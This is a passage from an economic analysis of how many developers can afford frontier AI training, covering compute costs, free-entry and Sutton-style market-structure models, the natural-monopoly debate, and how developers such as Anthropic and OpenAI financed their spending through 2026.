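|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | DeepSeek-V3's final run | thousands | nearly all |
| $1 billion | illustrative run in 2025 | hundreds | dozens, without much strain |
| $80 billion | 2030, growth of 2.4 | about seven | about ten on paper, two at the effort of the Moon programme |
| $525 billion | 2030, growth of 3.5 | none | the United States and perhaps China |

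Excluding banks, the companies that qualify at $80 billion are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-placed developers, aren't on that list because they rely partly on investors' money. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash in June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, so it could have paid for one $80 billion run. OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and could pay for a run only if its investors kept funding it.

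A government can afford $80 billion on paper if its total budget exceeds $1 trillion, since the project would then take at most 8% of the budget. Few governments would spend that much on one project. At its peak, NASA's budget took a share of US output that would equal $244 billion a year today. A country willing to spend the same share could raise $80 billion if its economy were at least a third the size of America's. Apart from the United States, only China has an economy that large, though the European Union would also qualify if it acted as one.

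About nine companies and two governments could pay for an $80 billion run. That is too many for a concentrated world, unless something other than cost keeps some of them out. The difficulty of building a frontier model might do so. Saudi Aramco has the cash but has never trained one, and several richer companies have struggled to turn spending into leading models. The hyperscalers' heavy spending on data centres is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because they can train on chips they already own and forgo the income from renting them out.

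A $525 billion training run would cost more than half of what the world spends on AI chips and data centres in a year. It would take about 1.6% of American output, twice NASA's peak share, and a larger share of China's. Companies could pay for it only if they pooled their resources or their cash flows grew severalfold. At 15% a year, a strong growth rate for firms of this size, their cash flows would only double by 2030.

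But these sums leave out the cost of experiments. If we start instead from the $10.6 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development in 2025, the cost in 2030 would be about $840 billion at the slower growth rate and $5.6 trillion at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, no company could pay that from its own cash, so on this broadest measure frontier training would be close to unaffordable for every company, not just for all but a few.

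### If AGI costs less, or the trend stops first

The projections assume that AGI will need whatever the largest run of 2030 costs. There is no particular reason why it should. Denain and Wu convert computation into money with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100-class chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. GATE puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $100 million if the chips ran at 28% of peak and cost $2 an hour each. GATE's central estimate is that training AGI would take some 600,000 times as much physical compute. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, such a run would cost around $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's annual output. The cost would be less than $3 billion at the low end of GATE's range, which hundreds of companies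 could pay, and more than anyone could pay at the high end.

The claim that only a few developers can pay holds only if the final training run costs between perhaps $50 billion and $1 trillion. That band covers little more than one order of magnitude in a range of eight. Its width doesn't give the probability of a concentrated world, because budgets rise and the cost of a given capability falls. Whatever AGI requires, the developer with the largest budget will be able to afford it first. Concentration depends on the cost at that moment and on how long the others then take to raise their budgets or wait for the price to fall.

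GPT-5 shows that progress doesn't always require a larger final training run. But frontier development can stay expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period. Developers that find a cheaper way to train tend to spend the savings on more experiments.

The trend could also stop before AGI arrives. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs can't keep getting longer. Beyond about nine months, a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would then need more power and equipment to run them.

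Power has not been the obstacle that some expected. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) extrapolated that AI supercomputers would need gigawatts by 2029, and by November 2026 the largest AI data centres were already approaching one gigawatt. Much larger runs would still need far more power. OpenAI rented an average of about 1.25 gigawatts of cloud capacity in 2025, at $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. At that price, an $80 billion run would use some 6 gigawatts for a year, about what outside forecasters expected OpenAI alone to have by the end of 2026. A $525 billion run would use 40 gigawatts, as much as forty of today's largest sites. The $80 billion run looks feasible by 2030, but the $525 billion run doesn't unless AI has begun to transform the economy.

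Chips are already scarce enough to raise prices. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor. Higher rents raise the cost of training for all developers who don't own chips, including newcomers with modest funds.

Investors may refuse to fund more spending before power or chips run short, and the effect on concentration would depend on which limit came first. If spending levelled off at $50–80 billion a year because investors would fund no more, the seven or so richest companies could all keep competing for as long as they wanted, and followers would have time to catch up. If chips or power ran short while money was still plentiful, the supply would go to companies that had signed contracts early, and a tenth company might be unable to buy any even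 with $80 billion to spend.

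## Commercial revenue and how many developers it can support

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together sold AI at a rate of about $130 billion a year. That is enough to fund frontier research at a few companies, but probably not at ten. The number of developers the market can support depends on how much of each dollar of revenue a developer keeps and how much it must spend on research to retain its customers, and both change as the market grows.

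### Who earns the money

Most current figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. A company that sells $5 billion in a month has a run rate of $60 billion. No auditor checks these figures, and each company decides what to include.

| Developer | Revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | 2025 | company filing |
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion | first half of 2026 | company filing |
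| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | third quarter of 2026 | press reports of what it told investors |
| Anthropic | about $81 billion a year | run rate, 31 October 2026 | company filing |
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | 2025 | leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI | nearly $50 billion a year | run rate, end of September 2026 | press report of documents for investors |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion a year | run rate, end of November 2026 | press report, unnamed sources |

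The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its annual run rate of $81 billion from a later filing. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only $67 billion, so sales were still rising in October. The run rate had already passed the $74 billion that investors expected for the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Anthropic also warned that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

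OpenAI's revenue appears to have stopped growing, at least for a while. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, the company's revenue run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* estimates that advertising on ChatGPT contributes only about $3 billion a year.

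The gap between the two companies' sales is uncertain because they count them differently. Anthropic's revenue includes sales of its models through Amazon and other cloud companies, while OpenAI's excludes sales through other companies' clouds. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported that OpenAI had indicated a run rate of $70 billion in September, then gave investors a figure $20 billion lower. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* attributed the higher figure to investors who had tried to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. If they did this correctly, the companies' sales are much closer than the figures of $81 billion and $50 billion imply.

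Other developers' revenue from models is harder to estimate. Google sells its models inside cloud contracts, subscriptions and search, so it is difficult to isolate what customers pay for the models themselves. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models and may earn nothing when another company hosts a copy, so their sales are a poor measure of how widely people use their models. Based on the two leaders' run rates, the whole market is worth at least about $130 billion a year. For the total to reach $200 billion, the other developers would together have to sell about $70 billion a year, which may not happen in 2026 but would happen soon at recent growth rates.

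Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and do office work. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with it in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But five customers provided roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

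### Prices, margins and ease of switching

Prices for a given level of quality have fallen very fast. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output with GPT-4 by 92% in less than 20 months. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI later charged $10 per million input tokens (small units of text) for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. Prices per token can overstate the saving, because reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

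In late 2024, frontier AI development looked likely to lose companies a lot of money. Sixteen developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and people who compared answers from the two highest-ranked models preferred the top one only 55% of the time. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of answering queries, let alone the cost of training.

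Anthropic's margins have since risen. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. Subtracting marketing and cloud resellers' fees leaves 66 cents. OpenAI's margin in 2025 was lower than that. It paid Microsoft about $6 billion, which was about 81% of its cost of revenue according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The full cost of revenue was therefore around $7.4 billion, which left OpenAI about 43 cents of each dollar.

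Anthropic lowered its prices and still kept more of each dollar of revenue, partly because it became more efficient and probably also because chips are scarce. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and a company that can't serve everyone who wants to buy has little reason to undercut its rivals. Its margin may therefore fall once the capacity it has ordered arrives. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.70 in the third.

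Customers can easily leave a developer. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, and many customers have no long-term contract. Customers do seem to move when a model disappoints. OpenAI's sales stalled after GPT-6.2 was poorly received, while Google's new Neon model gained share on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, which thezvi links to a period when its models compared badly with its rivals'.

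These episodes have other possible causes, including seasonal demand and a lack of chips. And Anthropic's customers have behaved as if they were very loyal. Those who were buying in September 2025 were, as a group, spending about nine times as much a year later, even after accounting for the ones who left or cut back. But Anthropic's models were among the best while that spending grew, so the growth is weak evidence of what customers would do if Anthropic fell a year behind.

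### Revenue pays for the leaders and attracts rivals

Revenue can both strengthen the leaders and attract rivals. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held almost $132 billion, as thezvi points out, so customers had paid for most of its spending until then. A newcomer without sales has to find its whole research budget elsewhere. Sales also help a developer sign long contracts for chips, which suppliers might refuse to a company with no income.

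But high margins give other companies a reason to enter, and some are well placed to do so. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, they and Microsoft also sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. As resellers, they can see how much customers will pay, and they already own chips and employ engineers. In December 2026 Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, to good early reviews.

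Korinek and Vipra saw the rise of xAI as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and its Grok-2 ranked third in the world within 17 months. But xAI later rented a giant data centre to Anthropic, which is less encouraging for newcomers. It had shown that a new company could get close to the frontier by spending enough, but not that customers would then pay for the next model. An entrant also takes some of its sales from existing developers, so the same customers have to support one more research budget.

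### How many firms a market can support

Economists use a simple free-entry model for this problem. Suppose buyers spend a total of S a year, and n identical firms each bear a fixed cost of F a year for research and training. Under quantity competition, also called Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price adjusts until everything sells.

A firm that supplies more lowers the price of everything it already sells. The fewer rivals it has, the more of that loss falls on itself, so it holds back supply and the price stays high. If c is the cost of serving one more unit, the price settles at c × n ÷ (n − 1). Each firm then keeps 1/n of its revenue after serving costs. Since its revenue is S/n, it keeps

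(S/n) × (1/n) = S/n²

New firms enter as long as this amount covers F, so the largest number of firms that can survive is the square root of S/F, rounded down.

If S is $200 billion and F is $10 billion, four firms can survive, each with $12.5 billion to pay for research. A fifth firm would reduce that to $8 billion each, and all five would lose money. If F is $50 billion and S is unchanged, two firms exactly break even and there is no room for a third. The square root appears because each entrant splits the sales further and lowers the margin, so the market has to become four times as large to support twice as many firms.

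Judging by recent research and development budgets, F is about $20 billion. OpenAI spent roughly that much in 2025, and Anthropic spent at almost the same annual rate in the first half of 2026. With F at $20 billion, the market can support two firms in the model if S is $130 billion and three if S is $200 billion. That matches the two or three developers that were close to the lead in June 2026.

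The match deserves little weight, because real margins differ from the model's. In the model, each of three identical firms would keep a third of its revenue after serving costs, but Anthropic keeps about two-thirds even after resellers' fees and marketing. If every developer could keep 66% regardless of how many rivals it had, the limit would be 0.66 × S/F, or four firms at $130 billion and six at $200 billion. New entrants would almost certainly push margins down, so the true limit is probably somewhere between the two calculations. By either calculation, revenue at the 2026 level supports a handful of frontier developers.

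The market can support fewer developers if their models are identical and they compete on price. Two such firms would undercut each other until the price fell to c, which leaves nothing to pay for F, so only one can stay in business. Korinek and Vipra described a similar situation in 2024. The leading developers survived it because their investors accepted losses and their models soon became less alike.

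Scarce chips make the milder model, in which firms compete on quantity, more realistic. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with the same result as firms that compete on quantity, because a firm gains nothing from undercutting a rival if it can't serve the extra customers. A glut of chips could therefore reduce the number of developers. If the data centres that companies have ordered open faster than demand grows, price competition would become harsher, and the developers that depend most on sales would get into financial trouble first.

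### When research spending grows with the market

So far F has stayed fixed, so a big enough market would eventually support dozens of developers. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. Technology determines some fixed costs, such as the price of a factory of the smallest efficient size. Firms choose others, such as research and advertising, to make their product more attractive than their rivals'. Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs, because competition determines their size and a firm can't recover them.

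In a larger market, a better product wins more sales, so each firm has a reason to spend more on improving its product. Rivals have to respond or lose their customers. Revenue growth then pays for larger research budgets instead of supporting more firms. In the simplest case, F is a constant share of S, so S cancels out of the formula. If F is always 5% of S, the limit is √20, or about 4.5, so a market of any size supports at most four firms.

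| Total spending (S) | Firms if F stays at $10 billion | Firms if F is 5% of S |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 4 | 4 |
| $800 billion | 8 | 4 |
| $3.2 trillion | 17 | 4 |

Frontier AI has the features that Sutton's argument needs. Research improves the product, customers move towards better models, and the same improvement helps with coding, law and customer service, so a developer can't easily avoid competition by specialising in one part of the market. Anthropic's spending fits the argument less well. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's research and development costs rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its revenue rose 14-fold. Its spending on compute for all purposes fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. If these trends continued, F would shrink relative to S and the market could support more firms.

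It probably won't continue, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and its spending has not yet caught up with its sales. EconoTimes reports that the company has committed $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than its revenue run rate in October 2026. PYMNTS reports a revenue target of $190–200 billion for 2028.

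These plans allow a rough estimate for 2028. If Anthropic meets its target and has about half of the market, S is $400 billion. If two-thirds of the $108 billion goes to research, the same share as for compute in the first half of 2026, F is about $70 billion and the limit is two firms. If only a third does, F is $36 billion and the limit is three. The market would have grown to between two and three times its present size without supporting any more firms, as Sutton's argument predicts. The calculation relies on one company's plans, though, and Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts.

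One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments, however, suggests that developers have less incentive to outspend their rivals. Doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute, so a rival that spends a tenth as much may have a product nearly as good. How far budgets escalate therefore depends on how much customers will pay for a small improvement. The swings in OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales suggest that many business customers will pay a lot.

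### The natural-monopoly dispute

A market is a natural monopoly if C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. If the cost is a fixed amount F plus c per unit, one firm can supply a market of any size more cheaply than two, because two firms pay F twice. The practical dispute is over whether the duplicated cost is large enough to drive rivals out.

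Goldstein and Salib illustrate their doubts with a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second company may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first company could, and the natural monopoly ends. The comparison works poorly for training, because a developer can serve more customers by copying its existing model onto more chips, without training it again. It works better for the chips, if each additional block of chips costs one large buyer more than it would cost another buyer.

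The case for natural monopoly rests on several arguments, some of which could hold even if others fail. Korinek and Vipra emphasise economies of scale and the importance of compute, data and talent. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whose *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls for government action now, likewise stress high fixed costs. Narechania adds the advantage of having users' data.

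Goldstein and Salib argue that the size of fixed costs matters only relative to demand. They compare the cost of training GPT-5, perhaps $1 billion, with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spends on running its models and its revenue of more than $10 billion. On those numbers, a second or third company could easily afford to enter the market.

But most research compute goes to experiments and other work, so a single training run is the wrong cost to compare with a year's revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. Goldstein and Salib assumed roughly the reverse ratio. With staff and other costs included, research and development came to about 60% of Anthropic's revenue, compared with almost 150% at OpenAI in 2025. These costs are not small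 relative to the demand that any one developer serves.

Goldstein and Salib reply, reasonably, that the developers' losses come from investing in growth and don't mean that past investments failed. One way to check this is to compare a developer's revenue with its research spending a year earlier, which paid for many of the models it was selling. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about $10.8 billion after serving costs, resellers' fees and marketing, more than five times what it had spent on research and development a year earlier. OpenAI's 2025 revenue left about $5.7 billion after serving costs, less than the $7.8 billion it had spent on research and development in 2024. So a company whose sales grow quickly enough can afford the fixed cost, but that cost is a serious barrier for other companies.

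Nobody in the dispute denies that an extra query costs little compared with training. Anthropic's accounts support this more strongly than the evidence from 2024 did, since its serving costs rose 2.3-fold while its revenue rose 14-fold. Some of that difference reflects more valuable uses and the shortage of chips, so the cost of an extra query may not have fallen as much as these figures suggest. Still, a company that spends 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue gains a great deal from being large.

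Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave aside whether scarce inputs keep other developers out. Their essay covers only the market for general-purpose models and treats chips and cloud computing as separate markets that others have studied. They concede that this excludes vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production. The omission matters more in 2026 than it did when the industry was smaller. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and have not been willing to sell it all the computing capacity it needs. Anthropic has had to turn to other suppliers, which raised its costs.

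This scarcity hurts newcomers, but it also makes a monopoly harder to achieve. If the largest cloud companies won't sell one developer everything it wants, that developer can't serve the entire market, and some customers have to go elsewhere. Anthropic's experience also shows that an independent company can turn to other suppliers when one is reluctant to sell. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and AMD. Few start-ups could sign even one of these contracts, since several require Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips.

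**Do fast followers erode the leaders' profits?** Goldstein and Salib argue that any period of monopoly pricing will be short, because a follower can soon train an equally good model for much less. They argue by analogy that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, a rival could have built a second line after a few years and ended the first railway's monopoly by competing on price.

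That argument describes well what happens to an old model. If it also described developers' overall profits, Anthropic's margins should have fallen as followers improved, but they rose. The railway comparison leaves out that customers keep moving to newer models. A leader loses its pricing power over last year's model but regains it with the next one, as long as enough customers want the best. Followers limit what it can charge for tasks that an older model already does well, and how much this costs the leaders depends on how many months behind the followers are. The best evidence for Goldstein and Salib's argument is OpenAI, whose growth stopped soon after a weak release. But much of the lost business seems to have gone to Anthropic and Google, which also train frontier models.

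**Does user data lock in the leader?** The argument for a data advantage comes from social media and search. A popular model attracts users, whose conversations provide training data that make the model better and more popular. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards one company. Goldstein and Salib reply that reinforcement learning has weakened this loop since late 2024. Models now improve mainly by practising on problems whose answers can be checked, so developers need good practice environments more than transcripts of users' chats. Even strong network effects don't necessarily produce a monopoly if customers can switch or use several products at once.

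The 2026 figures support them here. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, far more than any other product in Goldstein and Salib's account, and OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's stated run rate still passed OpenAI's within a year, whereas OpenAI should have pulled further ahead if user data decided the contest. Collecting more data may even reduce a developer's sales. thezvi mentions data retention problems with one of Anthropic's models among the reasons for the company's slower third quarter.

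Data could still matter, because records of how professionals use a model would help a developer design realistic practice tasks, and a model that remembers a customer's past work is harder to replace. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the advantage of size either. Practice environments take engineers to build and chips to run, so a developer that used to need more users now needs a larger research budget. User data gives large developers less of an advantage than it did, but they can still spend their revenue on research that brings in more revenue.

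Goldstein and Salib also describe a possible future in which AI companies have enormous revenue but very thin profit margins and no monopoly power. Part of this has already happened. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was just over 11%, despite a gross margin of 85%, according to unnamed sources cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance*. But thin profits are not evidence of many competitors. In the free-entry model, two firms with an F of $50 billion each make no profit, because they charge high prices but spend the money on research.

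Goldstein and Salib draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, to argue that some market power encourages innovation, since a company that expects to earn nothing from a better model won't pay to develop it. They would leave the industry alone for now. They may be right about prices and innovation, but they accept that a few companies may lead.

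### Developers that don't need the revenue

All these calculations apply to developers that depend on AI sales, but Google and Meta have other sources of revenue. Goldstein and Salib cite annual revenue of more than $400 billion for Google, so a research budget of $20 billion would take about 5% of it. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. Such companies can remain near the frontier for years without recovering F from AI customers, and they may find this worthwhile because better models protect their main business.

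The number of frontier developers can therefore exceed what model revenue supports. But a company that gives its models away or sells them below cost also takes revenue from the rest. In the free-entry model, if a subsidised competitor takes $70 billion of a $200 billion market, leaving $130 billion for the others, the number of them that can cover an F of $20 billion falls from three to two. A developer that depends on customers could be the one that has to stop, even if its model is as good as Google's.

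## How the spending is financed

Customers pay for only part of what frontier AI costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The money to cover such losses, and to pay in advance for the data centres that developers rent, comes from technology companies' other businesses, investors and lenders, suppliers that invest in their own customers, and states. Most of these sources favour developers that are already large.

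### Profits from other businesses

The biggest source of funding is the profit hyperscalers make on advertising, software and cloud computing. They spend it on data centres, partly for their own models and partly to rent out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. The first-quarter figure exceeds the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised in total by June.

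Very few companies have profits on this scale, and even theirs have limits. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. By autumn, Google's parent, Alphabet, had negative free cash flow for the second quarter in a row, meaning it invested more cash than its operations brought in. The Common Dreams opinion article *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* puts the shortfall at $9.1 billion.

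### Shares

Developers without a profitable parent sell shares, which give buyers a claim on future profits and never have to be repaid. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and another $65 billion in May. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026) put its valuation in May at $965 billion.

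Anthropic then went public in November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and selling shareholders received the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised more than $320 billion in 2026. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, raised $85.7 billion in its offering in June.

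Selling shares is in principle open to many developers, even a newcomer with no sales and nothing to offer a lender. In practice, investors put most of their money into the companies they think are winning, and they can change their minds quickly. OpenAI set out in autumn to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion at about $1.25 trillion, according to Fakti's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). It still hadn't closed the round in early December. If OpenAI has trouble raising $20 billion, a tenth developer is unlikely to raise the $80 billion that one frontier run might cost in 2030.

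### Loans and leases

Lenders care more about whether a borrower can repay than how much it might grow. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its junior debt trades at around 8.5%, according to thezvi. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents chips to AI developers, pays 16% on long-term debt, according to a second-hand figure in the Common Dreams article. Annual interest on $10 billion of debt would be $1.6 billion at CoreWeave's rate and about $850 million at Anthropic's.

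Chips are poor security for a loan. If a chip keeps 72% of its value each year, the historical rate, it is worth 19% of its original price after five years. Lenders therefore depend on rent and want a customer who has signed a long contract. In June the newsletter Augment Pulse described such a deal. A company created for the purpose would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent would repay the lenders. Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for the holders of the safer notes. The aim was reportedly to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. The deal had not publicly closed when the newsletter appeared.

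A developer's promise to pay can help other companies borrow, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments that can be terminated or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Some of that capacity may never be built if lenders stop funding it. Debt financing still favours a few developers, because a start-up without sales can't offer anyone a credible ten-year contract.

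### States and sovereign funds

Sovereign funds, which invest a state's savings, often buy shares in the same rounds as private investors, so their total contribution is hard to estimate. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) lists sovereign funds, venture capital firms and large technology companies as the backers of the AI race before Anthropic's listing.

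A fund that wants a good return will usually add to an existing leader's money. But a state could also accept a poor return to have a developer of its own, and that would add a competitor that private investors would not support. State money is thus the source most likely to increase the number of developers, although few states can afford the largest training runs. (A government might instead put all its money into a single national project, which would have the opposite effect.)

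### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft pledged $15 billion to Anthropic, which committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The money moves as follows:

1. Nvidia and Microsoft pay Anthropic and receive a stake in the company.
2. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing capacity over several years.
3. Microsoft uses some of its revenue to build data centres and fill them with chips, many of which it buys from Nvidia.
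4. Nvidia makes a profit on the chips, which it can invest in Anthropic again or in another customer.

Mint's *Cracks are appearing in OpenAI’s dominant façade* describes the 2025 deal as making AI "more circular". If Anthropic had no customers, the deal would mostly turn the suppliers' own money into sales. But the suppliers' pledge covers only half the cloud contract, so Anthropic has to get the other $15 billion from customers or other investors. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was nearly $17 billion, so real demand now exceeds the sum that the suppliers put in.

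The arrangement makes the suppliers' risks larger and ties them together. Suppose Anthropic had failed after receiving the full $15 billion and paying Microsoft $10 billion. An ordinary supplier would have lost $20 billion in future sales but kept the chips, which it could rent to someone else. These two suppliers would also have lost their $15 billion stake, and they would have needed new customers just when the failure had alarmed the industry. Nvidia would probably have lost chip orders too. Selling shares reduces Anthropic's own risk, because it doesn't have to repay the money, but the cloud contract increases it, because Anthropic must pay Microsoft the $31 billion listed in its prospectus regardless of how much computing it uses.

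Amazon invests in Anthropic, lends to it and supplies it with computing capacity. It put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, and it has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It also offers Anthropic a credit facility, and the amount Anthropic can borrow rises as Amazon delivers more computing capacity.

Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares worth over $100 billion at the offering price, but these shares carry no ordinary votes, and the founders have 50.1% of the vote. "Controlling" therefore does not describe these stakes well, although a former Federal Trade Commission official argues in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* that hyperscalers take controlling stakes in AI companies and so ensure that the industry serves their infrastructure. The hyperscalers' power over Anthropic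 comes mainly from the chips they supply. Anthropic can't easily replace Amazon's data centres, and it must keep paying for most of what it ordered even if another supplier offers a better price. Having several suppliers gives it some protection, since no single one can stop its work.

Investment by suppliers has so far helped keep more than one leading developer in business. Microsoft agreed to fund OpenAI's closest rival while it was OpenAI's main backer. Nvidia also has a reason to support several developers, because a single dominant one could bargain down the price of its chips. But suppliers look for customers that can order tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing, and there are only a few. The AI Now Institute argues that the cloud owners can bear short-term losses and are best placed to gain in the long run, because they earn rent from whichever developer succeeds.

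### Renting chips from a rival

Anthropic also gets computing capacity from a direct competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built to train its own models and that has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Three months earlier, Elon Musk, who controls the supplier, SpaceX, had called Anthropic's model "misanthropic and evil". IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that the first agreement came to about $1.25 billion a month. Several extensions then added capacity at Colossus 2, and the companies expected payments to reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029.

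Both companies had good reasons to put that aside. Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and xAI hardly used Colossus 1. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. The full rent of $9.3 billion a quarter would be more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

The deal is easier to end than most of Anthropic's contracts. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), either side can cancel each agreement with 90 days' notice after its initial period expires, in January or March 2027, while Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). In November he said that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity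 back but that he expected the opposite.

For now, the rental gives a stronger developer the use of more chips and gives a weaker developer income while it remains a potential competitor. SpaceX could take back its chips and train a large model in 2027, so it still counts as an actor that might reach AGI. If Musk thought that AGI was close, he would have a reason to do so, and Anthropic would lose a large part of its computing capacity within months, when its lead would matter most. Much of the capacity that might replace it won't be ready by then. Of the $213.8 billion in commitments that are conditional or terminable, Anthropic expects to incur only $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027.

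### The gap at OpenAI

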